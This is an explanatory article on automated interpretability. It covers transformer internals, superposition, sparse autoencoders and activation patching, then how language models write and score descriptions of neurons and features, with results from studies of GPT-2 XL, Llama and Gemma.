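# Automated inspection of neural network internals

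## What there is to inspect, and why people need machine help

Automated inspection of neural network internals is the use of software, much of it built on language models, to work out what the parts of a trained neural network do. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside a network as well as its outputs. Inspection is needed because engineers choose the training procedure but, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out, they do not choose what the network learns. Training produces a file of millions or billions of numbers, with no explanation of what any of them does.

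Researchers call the network under inspection the target model. Today it is usually a transformer, the design behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### One sentence through a transformer

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the words "The Colosseum is in the city of" to show non-experts the inside of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a language model whose weights Meta has published. The model continues with "Rome".

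A tokenizer first splits the text into words and word fragments called tokens. "Colosseum" becomes four tokens, the last of which is "um". For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers fixed during training. The list has 1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, and can have tens of thousands in the largest models.

That list is the starting state of the residual stream, a running list of numbers that every layer takes as input and adds to. Each token position has its own stream. If h(ℓ) stands for the stream at one position after layer ℓ, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

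h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where a(ℓ) comes from the layer's attention heads and m(ℓ) from its multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The stream at any depth is therefore the original list plus everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their analysis on this sum, because it lets a researcher ask what any single component contributed. Any such value that the model computes along the way, whether one number or a whole list, is an activation.

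Attention heads move information between positions. At the final "of", a head compares a list computed from that position (the query) with a list computed from each position so far (the keys). The better a position's key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. The head then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the stream at "of". Information can flow only forwards through the text, so "of" can receive something about the Colosseum from "um" but can't send anything back.

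The MLP contains the neurons and works on one position at a time. Each neuron multiplies the numbers in the stream by its own weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a function that turns negative totals into zero or something close to it. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. The larger the activation, the more of its fixed output pattern the neuron adds to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers. In GPT-2 XL, that comes to 6,400 neurons in each of 48 layers.

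After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), the probability of "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in the city of" was 0.923. It fell to 0.001 when the researchers added random noise to the starting lists of numbers for "The Space Needle". To write more than one token, the model appends the token it chose and runs again.

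### Why a neuron may stand for several things

A neuron is the obvious thing to inspect, since it gives a single number at each position. One can collect the texts that make the number large and look for what they have in common. Sometimes they share a clear theme, but often they don't, because the neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, code snippets and proper names.

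The best-known explanation is superposition. It assumes that a feature, a property such as "this text is in French", corresponds to a direction in the space of activations rather than to one neuron. A space with n dimensions can fit only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. The hypothesis is that networks use these extra directions to store many more features than they have dimensions. The features then overlap a little, and a neuron that is part of several feature directions responds to all of those features.

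In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced the effect in networks small enough to draw. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was absent four times in five, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

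The drawback of the pentagon is that features leak into one another. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour, even when the neighbouring features are absent. It registers at about −0.81 on the two far directions, but this does no harm because the network's last step turns negative numbers into zero. The leakage onto neighbours is tolerable as long as features are rare and seldom appear together. Researchers still dispute whether large language models store their features this way.

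### Features and circuits

If features are directions, a second network might be able to find them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained for this. It takes an activation h from one place in the target model and turns it into a much longer list z, nearly all zeros. It then rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions, one for each entry of z, in the amounts that z gives. Call the rebuilt version ĥ. Training adjusts the SAE to make this quantity small, on average over a large body of text:

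‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes every active feature by its size, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Counting the non-zero entries would penalize feature use more directly, but a count provides no useful gradient for training. Penalizing the sum of sizes is known to make the SAE underestimate features that are clearly present. A later variant, the top-k SAE, removes the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries, with k often between 32 and 150.

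According to Barez and colleagues, the standard SAE for a model's middle layers lists four to eight times as many directions as the activation has numbers. Many of the resulting features are easier to interpret than neurons, but none comes with a name. An SAE might give the amount of direction 9,114 at each token, and somebody still has to read the texts to work out what that direction represents.

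A model's behaviour usually depends on several parts working together, so knowing what each part responds to does not explain it. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one behaviour. In the textbook example, a small transformer is given the tokens A B C A B and predicts C. One attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about B. A second head, at the later B, attends to the position holding that information and raises the probability of C. Few circuits in large models are this clean. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

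### Watching and intervening

There are two ways to study an activation, and they support different conclusions. The first is to observe it. Lincroft and colleagues gave the Llama model a companion sentence, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and converted its activation at "Tower" after layer 20 directly into vocabulary scores, as if that were the model's last layer. "France" ranked first and "Paris" third, so the activation contained information about the place, but observation can't show whether the model goes on to use it.

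An intervention can. In patching, the researcher replaces an activation with its value from a run on a different input. Lincroft and colleagues took that layer-20 activation at "Tower" and put it in the place of the layer-20 activation at "um" in the Colosseum sentence. Everything after that point ran as usual, and the model answered "Paris" instead of "Rome". The size of such an effect is a subtraction:

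effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

where M is some measure of the output, for instance the score of "Rome" minus the score of "Paris".

This result shows that one activation, at one layer and one position, was enough to change the answer, but not that the model stores the fact only there. The choice of second sentence also matters, because patching detects only what differs between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that patching from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would locate where the model represents the language, while patching from one about the Louvre would locate where it processes the landmark. They also warn that if either of two components can do a job, disabling one changes nothing, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that it has no role. Language models do contain such backup attention heads.

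For these reasons researchers rarely stop at one patch. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements. Adding noise to the subject of each sentence cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored the clean activations one at a time, across layers and positions. Restoring a single activation, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Each restoration requires a separate run of the model, so even a modest question of this type takes a great many runs.

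### The arithmetic of doing it by hand

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 MLP neurons, with 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. If a person spent ten minutes on each neuron, enough to read some examples and write a one-line description, the work would take 51,200 hours, or more than 25 years at 2,000 hours a year. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny compared with current models.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) add more to inspect. For GPT-2 XL, an SAE eight times as wide as the residual stream, trained at each of the 48 layers, would add 614,400 features. Researchers have extracted millions of features from larger models, and each million would take one person 83 years to inspect. Circuits add even more because they depend on connections, and GPT-2 XL has about 46 billion pairs of neurons in different layers.

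Good software for running experiments doesn't remove the bottleneck of having someone read the results. Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop in which thirteen philosophy graduate students used a ready-made notebook to examine a Llama model. One student generated so many variants of a prompt that there were too many graphs to look at.

People also can't easily check every machine-written explanation afterwards. One safeguard Barez and colleagues propose is for human experts to review a random sample, such as 5%. For the neurons of GPT-2 XL, that is 15,360 explanations. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take one person more than a year of full-time work.

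### Four jobs for a machine

The work divides into four jobs, and researchers have automated each of them to some degree.

The first step is to find which of the 307,200 neurons bear on why the model wrote "Rome". A program can rank them by their estimated effect on the answer, or search for those connected with a given subject. Many neurons and features respond to much the same thing, so the next step is to group them, because a person can review fifty groups but not fifty thousand single items. A language model, called the explainer, then describes in words what a neuron, feature or group does. The last step is to test the description, either by using it to predict activations on new text or by intervening to see whether the output changes as the description implies.

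Barez and colleagues describe a similar workflow, with stages for discovery, prioritisation, explanation and validation. In these stages, people respectively set the scope, adjust the rankings, audit a sample and investigate failures. Grouping is not a separate stage, but they note that feature-level circuits can have too many nodes to understand until someone prunes or clusters them. In the newest systems, one language-model agent does several of these jobs, choosing its own tools and next steps.

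Testing a description is the easiest job to skimp on, because a description can fit every example and still miss what the component does. OpenAI describes a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The examples that activate it would look the same in either case, so researchers can only distinguish the two by looking at its effect on later computation.

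### From labelled images to language models

Before inspection was automated, researchers examined neurons by eye. In the mid-2010s, they studied recurrent networks, an older design for processing text, and found individual neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

The first automatic methods came from computer vision, according to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025). Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, used images in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit of a vision network, the program measured how well the regions that activated the unit overlapped with the marked regions, and gave the unit the best-matching label. It could only use labels from a fixed list. MILAN, which Evan Hernandez and colleagues published in 2022, could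 compose a new phrase for each unit. It learned from descriptions that people had written of image regions, and it favoured wording specific to the unit over wording that would suit almost any unit.

Researchers then began using language models to write neuron descriptions. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*).

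## Describing a neuron or feature from examples

Most automatic descriptions of neurons and features are still based on the method that Bills and colleagues used on GPT-2 XL. The method uses a target model, an explainer, and a simulator, which is a language model that tests each description.

### The standard procedure

A program runs tens of thousands of short texts, or far more, through the target model and records the neuron's activation at every token. It then ranks the texts by their highest activation and keeps the top ones.

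The explainer then receives a few of these texts. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used version of this step from Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions. In this version, the explainer receives five texts, each laid out as a list of tokens with their activations rescaled from 0 to 10. After three worked examples in the prompt, the explainer has to continue the sentence "the main thing this neuron does is find". The answer is usually a short phrase.

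A phrase that fits five texts may not fit a sixth, so the program uses the simulator to test it on new texts. The simulator gets the phrase and the new texts, but not the activations. For each token, it gives a probability to each number from 0 to 10, and the program averages the numbers, weighted by those probabilities, to get the prediction. If the simulator gives 7 a probability of 0.7, 8 a probability of 0.2 and 0 a probability of 0.1, the prediction is 6.5.

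The last step compares the predictions with the truth. Suppose the description is "words about winter weather" and the new text has five tokens:

| | They | expected | snow | by | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The score is the Pearson correlation between the two rows. With a for the true values, p for the predictions, and ā and p̄ for their averages,

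r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)² )

The actual activations average 2 and the predictions average 1.6. The numerator is 40 and the two sums in the denominator are 48 and 37.2, so r is about 0.95. The simulator missed the small activation on "Friday", but this lowers the score only slightly because the large activation on "snow" dominates. If the simulator had put the 7 on "expected" and the 1 on "snow", r would have been −0.19. Correlation ignores overall size, so halving every prediction would leave the score at 0.95.

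A real score pools the tokens of many texts, typically 20 that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. Most neurons don't activate on most random text, so a purely random test set would contain little to predict. The five random texts penalise descriptions so broad that they fit everything. Feldhus and Kopf note that the simulator is itself an opaque model, so a high score may partly reflect its own skill at matching patterns. Some later scores, called detection and fuzzing, require only a yes-or-no judgement of whether a text or a token fits the description.

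### GPT-4's results on GPT-2 XL

The 2023 scores were low, averaging 0.151 according to *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI added that most of these well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 failed to explain many interesting neurons. Human writers produced better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

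Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on how the neuron responded to them, and when the explainer was more capable. But scores "plummet" as the target model grows, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) write in *Automated Interpretability*, their class notes on the work.

A neuron's description may score poorly because the explainer is weak or because the neuron is hard to describe. One experiment by the OpenAI team bears on this question. The team started from a random direction in the activations of layer 10, had GPT-4 describe it, and then adjusted the direction so that its activations matched the description better. After several rounds, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the neurons of the same layer. The procedure selects for high scores, so it does not prove that the directions matter to the model, but it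 does show that GPT-4 could describe some directions in that layer well.

Correlation also leaves out whether the description captures anything the rest of the network uses. To check this, the team replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions and measured how far the target model's output probabilities moved. They compared the disturbance with the one caused by holding the neuron at its average value:

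ablation score = 1 − (disturbance from predicted values) / (disturbance from average value)

A score of 1 means the predictions could replace the neuron without changing the output. This test takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

OpenAI listed other limits. A neuron may behave in a way too complex for a short phrase, or represent a concept for which people have no word. Because a description only records a correlation, even one with a high score may fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) later applied a stricter test, treating each of GPT-4's descriptions as a claim that the neuron activates on all texts about a concept and on no others. Even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates. When the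 researchers intervened on the neurons, they found little or no causal effect on the concepts named.

### Writing many descriptions and keeping the best

Much of the improvement since then has come from drafting more than one description. Choi and colleagues at Transluce described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For one neuron in the last layer, the explainer produced five candidate descriptions. Four of them, including "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The other scored 0.86 and listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", a pattern the explainer would probably have missed with a single draft.

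Scoring every draft with a large simulator takes much more compute than writing the drafts, so they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict activations directly. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, kept the highest-scoring description for each neuron, and trained GPT-4o-mini to write descriptions like those. The trained explainer wrote 25 drafts for every neuron in Llama. These neurons can take negative as well as positive values, so each needed two descriptions. One neuron, for instance, is strongly positive on text about the East Coast of the United States and strongly negative on text about the West Coast.

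Describing the neurons cost about $21,000 in total, or 4.6 cents each. Returns on extra draft descriptions diminish quickly, and an untrained explainer would need about 150 drafts to match 50 from the trained one. Variety among the drafts seems to matter most. Asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered the scores, which the researchers attributed to the drafts becoming more alike.

They also compared the system with the highest-scoring of four human experts, who was one of the paper's authors. This expert described 100 neurons in six hours, with access to the simulator and the chance to revise. The system's descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for the expert's, and scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons.

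The simulator behind the 0.61 had learned from machine-written descriptions, so it might favour their style. When a larger Llama model without that training was used as the simulator, both scores fell, to 0.38 and 0.34, and the gap narrowed. The 0.61 also cannot be compared with the 0.151 from 2023, because the target model, the texts and the simulator had all changed. The safest reading is that, by this measure, a cheap automatic system now describes neurons about as well as a practised person.

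### Describing what a feature causes

All of these descriptions concern what activates a neuron or feature. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, argue that a description should also cover the feature's effect on the model's output. One of their features activates mainly on sentences about business and competition, but when they amplify it, the model writes about war. Together, these observations suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

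They tried two ways of finding the output half. The cheaper one, VocabProj, takes the direction v that the feature adds to the residual stream and converts it directly into vocabulary scores, as Lincroft and colleagues did with the activation at "Tower":

w = U · LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the model's last rescaling step, and U is the matrix that produces the scores. The explainer is given the 50 tokens with the highest scores in w and the 50 with the lowest, and writes a description from them. This takes a single matrix multiplication and no texts. The other method, TokenChange, intervenes on the model by holding the feature at a high value while running 32 short random texts, then gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most.

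The researchers compared these methods with the usual one on roughly 12,000 features and neurons from four models. In the input test, a language model read a description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation than the other five. In the output test, the target model continued prompts such as "I think" with the feature amplified, then with each of two random features amplified instead. A judge model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, with a one in three chance of guessing right.

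Descriptions from top texts generally scored higher on the input test, and descriptions from outputs generally scored higher on the output test, often by wide margins. Transluce's descriptions scored highest on the input test but below the output-based methods on the output test. Combining the kinds of evidence worked best overall. For Gemma-2, combined descriptions beat the best single method by 6 to 10 percentage points on both tests.

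To see how often the input and output descriptions differ, the researchers read both for 100 features, all of which had passed both tests. In 41 pairs the descriptions were similar. In 23 they covered different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23 the output description was a more general version of the input one. The remaining 13 had no clear connection.

Output-based descriptions also helped with "dead" features, which had never activated on any text in the collection used to study them. The researchers built prompts for 1,850 of these features, using the tokens that each one promoted or suppressed, and activated 576. For most of those, a start-of-text marker followed by one well-chosen token was enough.

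VocabProj can describe only what the vocabulary can express. For example, no obvious list of tokens describes a feature that tracks position in a sentence. The method also works poorly in early layers, where much computation remains between the feature and the output. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, question the assumption that every SAE feature has a meaning to describe. They analyse features from the weights, without activation data, and look for computational roles that result from how the SAE was trained.

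### Replacing prose with a stricter language

Prose descriptions tend to be wordy and vague, and two descriptions of the same pattern rarely match. Boggust and colleagues had the explainer write in a small formal language modelled on regular expressions, the search patterns used in programming. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches all forms of a word, and a "field" matches anything in a category, such as colours. The explainer can put these in sequence, offer alternatives, make a part optional, or restrict the whole pattern to a context such as politics. A feature for times of day followed by "p.m." is written as `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`.

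The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly. In one test, a model wrote new texts from each description, and the researchers checked whether those texts activated the feature more than random texts did. For GPT-2 features, the formal descriptions scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the better prose method and 0.45 for the other, which was based on Bills and colleagues' prompt. On some other measures, the researchers could not rule out a loss of more than five percentage points.

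The advantage of formal descriptions is that they are shorter and more consistent. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 for the better prose method. When the explainer was given different samples of texts for the same feature, it produced an identical formal description 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the older prose method and 0% for the better one. Consistent descriptions make it easier to spot two features that do the same thing.

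People also seem to benefit from formal descriptions. Twenty-four AI experts read descriptions of features and, for each one, wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that should not. On 9 of 12 features, formal descriptions helped them separate the two more clearly than prose descriptions did. One feature responded to variants of "expected to", but its prose description added a remark about anticipating future events. A participant relied on that remark and offered, as a near miss, a sentence about someone not knowing what "expected to" means, which activated the feature strongly. Formal descriptions could also mislead by being too brief. For a feature that responds to days of the week in full sentences, the formal description led many people to write just "Monday", which barely activated it. The study used only 12 features, all chosen because they already had accurate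 descriptions, so it doesn't show how people would fare with a typical feature.

### Reading a feature's direction without any texts

Collecting the texts that most activate each feature is slow, and has to be repeated for every new SAE. But each SAE feature already has a direction in the target model's activations, which a language model can take as input instead. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) inserted this direction into an explainer model's prompt in place of a word's embedding, and trained the explainer to produce the feature's existing label from Neuronpedia.

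The researchers investigated whether a model explains its own features better than another model does. The model being explained was Llama-3.1-8B, and each explainer started as a copy of one of the models below. The researchers tested the explainers on 1,550 features left out of training and on whole activations, which the explainers had not seen in training. All scores are out of 100.

| Explainer | Agreement with existing label | Simulation score, features | Simulation score, whole activations |
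|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (same as target) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, activations aligned first | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Copying the label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |

"Aligned" here means that the researchers first trained a conversion between the two models' activations. Models seem to explain a target better when their internal representations are similar to its own, and using a copy of the target is the surest way to get that similarity. Llama-3-8B, a different model released earlier, explained the target just as well as the target explained itself, and the 70-billion-parameter model improved greatly once its activations were aligned with the target's. Li and colleagues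 take the results as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own internals, which is a broader claim than the table supports.

Labels are expensive, so it is useful that the Llama explainer reached 71% of its final performance with 0.8% of the training features. Qwen3-8B reached 35% of its own with the same share. Trained explainers also scored slightly higher than the existing labels in simulation (45.1 versus 43.3), apparently because many of those labels are poor. The researchers examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero and attributed only 27 of the zeros to the explainer. They attributed most of the rest to faulty labels, inconsistent judging or features that rarely activate.

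Two further experiments tested whether models could predict the results of interventions. In the first, models predicted how patching would affect an answer, and each model predicted its own outcomes better than the other model did. Llama got 48.6% of its own outcomes exactly right, against 41.7% for Qwen, and Qwen got 64.0% of its own, against 54.1% for Llama. The second experiment removed a hint from a multiple-choice question. Qwen, the more capable model, correctly predicted the effect on Llama's answer 33.1% of the time, compared with 18.2% for Llama itself.

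Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, also work from the direction alone, but add it partway through the explainer. At a chosen layer, they change the activation h at several positions of a fixed prompt:

h′ = h + α n v̂

Here v̂ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, n is the average length of the activations at those positions, and α, normally 0.2, sets the strength. Training updates only the parts of the model after that layer. Success is measured by how often a judge model rates the new description as agreeing with the one on Neuronpedia.

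The best version, built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and trained on 48,000 labelled features, agreed on 52.3% of ordinary test features. Agreement reached 80.5% for features near the start of the SAE's list, which the SAE's training favours. Without training, the same model agreed on 1.6% of ordinary features, and training on 1,500 examples raised that to 36.4%. Smaller models did much worse, with the 1-billion-parameter version agreeing on only about 5% of features from a late layer.

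The trained explainer also worked on a different SAE for the same layer without further training, with 64.4% agreement on ordinary features. To use it on SAEs from smaller Gemma models, the researchers learned a conversion between the two models' activations. With this conversion, the explainer scored slightly higher than one built for the 1-billion-parameter model (18.2% against 17.6%), but lower than one built for the 4-billion-parameter model (32.8% against 37.6%).

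Some results suggest that the explainer has learned more than a lookup from directions to phrases. Given a direction for love and enthusiasm together with one for coffee, it wrote "love of coffee". For a feature that Neuronpedia labeled "lasting, enduring, eternal states", the explainer wrote "forever", and the feature's activation peaked on that word in all of the top texts. However, these are selected examples, and the agreement figures measure closeness to earlier labels, which may be wrong.

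Such explainers can describe features without having been trained on them. The post *explaining sae features with foreign natural language* reports that a verbaliser trained on whole activations, each from one position in one text, can often describe an SAE direction coherently too.

### The trouble with top examples

Explainers that take a direction as input need no example texts when they run, but they were trained on labels that other models wrote after reading the texts that activate each unit most strongly. So they can inherit the main weakness of the standard procedure, which is that these texts show only the extreme of a unit's range.

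A neuron that is active at one token in a thousand is active a million times in a billion tokens, but Choi and colleagues show their explainer only 10 to 20 excerpts. The weaker activations that top excerpts leave out can matter more in total, because a neuron adds its output pattern to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 9 at 1,000 places in biblical text and 3 at 100,000 places in unrelated text. The top examples are all biblical, and "biblical text" describes them perfectly, but the activations add up to 9,000 in the biblical text and 300,000 in the unrelated text.

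While using their own neuron descriptions to investigate Llama's mistakes, Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no connection to the Bible. They also found that the behaviour they wanted to explain sometimes depended on activations well below the top of the range. The simulation score does little to reveal these problems, because 20 of its 25 test texts also come from the top of the range.

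The obvious remedy is to show the explainer texts from the whole range. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) offer guidelines for writing descriptions that hold across a broader set of activating texts. But top texts became standard because OpenAI's team found that GPT-4 wrote better descriptions from them than from random ones. A wider sample is also more likely to include the unrelated things that a polysemantic neuron responds to, which the explainer must then fit into one phrase. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) find that automatic descriptions of SAE features already tend to be too broad and to overlook polysemanticity. According to *NeuronScope* (2026), insisting on a single description for each neuron causes the vague generalisations.

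## How descriptions are scored, and what a score misses

Simulation is too expensive for testing millions of descriptions. To score one feature on 100 snippets of 32 tokens, the simulator has to make 3,200 predictions. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, scoring 100,000 features this way with Claude 3.5 Sonnet costs about $219,000 if the simulator works token by token. Taking all the predictions from a single pass would cut the cost to $31,500, but this requires probabilities that the providers of leading closed models do not release.

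Paulo and colleagues argue that predicting every activation is also unnecessary for SAE features. Such a feature is zero on almost all text, so most of its variation is in whether it is active at all. A good description should therefore let a reader sort snippets into those that activate the feature and those that don't. Four of their five lower-compute scores measure this sorting, and the fifth measures the feature's effect on the output.

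### Five cheaper tests

In detection, a language model judge receives the description and five snippets in mixed order, and answers 1 for each snippet that fits the description and 0 for each that doesn't. If the description is about the tight end position in American football, a snippet about the tight end Rob Gronkowski should get a 1, and a snippet about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* should get a 0. The score is the share of correct answers, usually on 100 activating and 100 non-activating snippets, so guessing gives about 50%. The activating snippets include ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range, so the test isn't limited to the snippets that activate the feature most strongly.

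Fuzzing is the same test at the level of tokens. Each snippet has some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether every marked token fits the description. The marks are on tokens where the feature is active in half of the snippets, and on tokens where it isn't in the rest.

Surprisal scoring involves no question. A base model, one trained only to continue text, computes how probable a snippet x is after the description z, and how probable it is after a stock description z₀, "Various unrelated sentences":

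gain(x) = log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

A good description should raise the probability of activating snippets more than that of non-activating ones. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the probability that a random activating snippet has a larger increase than a random non-activating one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level.

Embedding scoring uses the least compute. A small model with 400 million parameters converts the description and each snippet into lists of numbers, and a program measures how similar each snippet's list is to the description's. The score is the AUC of those similarities.

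Intervention scoring amplifies the feature while the target model continues a prompt by up to eight tokens. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, reads the continuation and then the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of". The researchers record the probability it gives to the description as the next words, and compare it with the probability after a normal continuation of the same prompt:

S = average of [ log p(z | amplified text) − log p(z | normal text) ]

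The average covers 30 prompts. A strong enough intervention can make a model repeat one word forever, which is easy to describe. Scores are therefore comparable only between interventions that shift the output probabilities by the same amount.

Paulo and colleagues tested these scores on SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 16,000 to 262,000 features each. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and judged most of them. On a test set of just over 500 features, the median score was 76% for fuzzing and 74% for detection, compared with 51% for random descriptions. To see how closely the scores agree, the researchers applied every method except intervention scoring to the same 800 descriptions. They also had people rate 81 descriptions against a total of 700 snippets. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two methods put the descriptions in the same order.

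| Score | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, single pass | $3,600 | – | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | $50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | not given | 0.15 | 0.34 |

The costs are for Llama 3.1 70B, except for embedding. Fuzzing is closest to simulation because both depend on picking the right token, while detection depends on recognising the right kind of text. One description, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It was accurate about the tokens but so vague about their context that the judge did worse than chance on whole snippets. A description of web links with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing judge only had to tell marked links from other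 marked text, whereas the simulator had to work out which part of each link activated the feature.

### Precision, recall and rare features

Two different errors can lower any of the sorting scores. A false alarm is a snippet that fits the description but doesn't activate the unit. A miss is a snippet that activates the unit but doesn't fit the description. Precision and recall measure them separately:

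precision = (snippets that fit and activate) / (all snippets that fit)

recall = (snippets that fit and activate) / (all snippets that activate)

Some papers swap the names "precision" and "recall" because they treat the unit as a detector for the concept. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

Suppose a feature is active in 1 of every 1,000 snippets. Its description fits 90% of the snippets that activate it and 5% of those that don't. In 100,000 snippets of ordinary text, the counts are:

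| | Fits the description | Doesn't fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Feature inactive | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

On a test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating snippets, the judge correctly classifies 90% of the activating snippets and 95% of the non-activating ones, for a score of 92.5%. At the same rates, in 100,000 snippets of ordinary text of which 100 activate the feature, the judge would label 5,085 as activating. Only 90 of those would actually activate it, a precision of 1.8%.

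Raising the precision to 50% would require cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.09%, but the balanced score would rise only from 92.5% to 95%. A test with 100 non-activating snippets can't measure a rate that low. Even if the judge raises no false alarms on the 100 snippets, the true rate could plausibly be 3%, which would leave the precision at about 3%.

Paulo and colleagues report that most of their features are active in less than 0.1% of the text they used. They also point out that random non-activating snippets make the test too easy. If a feature responds to one word only in a particular context, a random snippet will seldom contain the word, so the test can't show whether the context matters. They suggest drawing harder snippets from texts that activate similar features, since earlier work found that many descriptions don't distinguish between such features.

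### How GPT-4's most confident descriptions did

A researcher can get around a feature's rarity by starting with texts that fit its description. Huang and colleagues did this in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) for GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. They randomly chose 300 of the about 1,700 descriptions with simulation scores of at least 0.8. OpenAI had reported about 1,000 such descriptions.

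To measure precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put each one in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron activated. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether those strings fitted the description. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50, with an F1 of 0.56. On average, about a third of the matching phrases didn't activate the neuron, and half of the strings that did activate it didn't fit the description. One neuron described as responding to days of the week activated on a sentence about Wednesday and on another about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, but not on one about Thursday.

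Within this group, the simulation score had almost no correlation with F1 (−0.1), although any correlation would be weak among scores that are all above 0.8. To explain how a poor description can get a high score, the researchers give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The top texts all contain "2000", and a handful of random texts will almost never contain "2001". The description can therefore get a perfect simulation score even if half of the texts that fit it don't activate the neuron.

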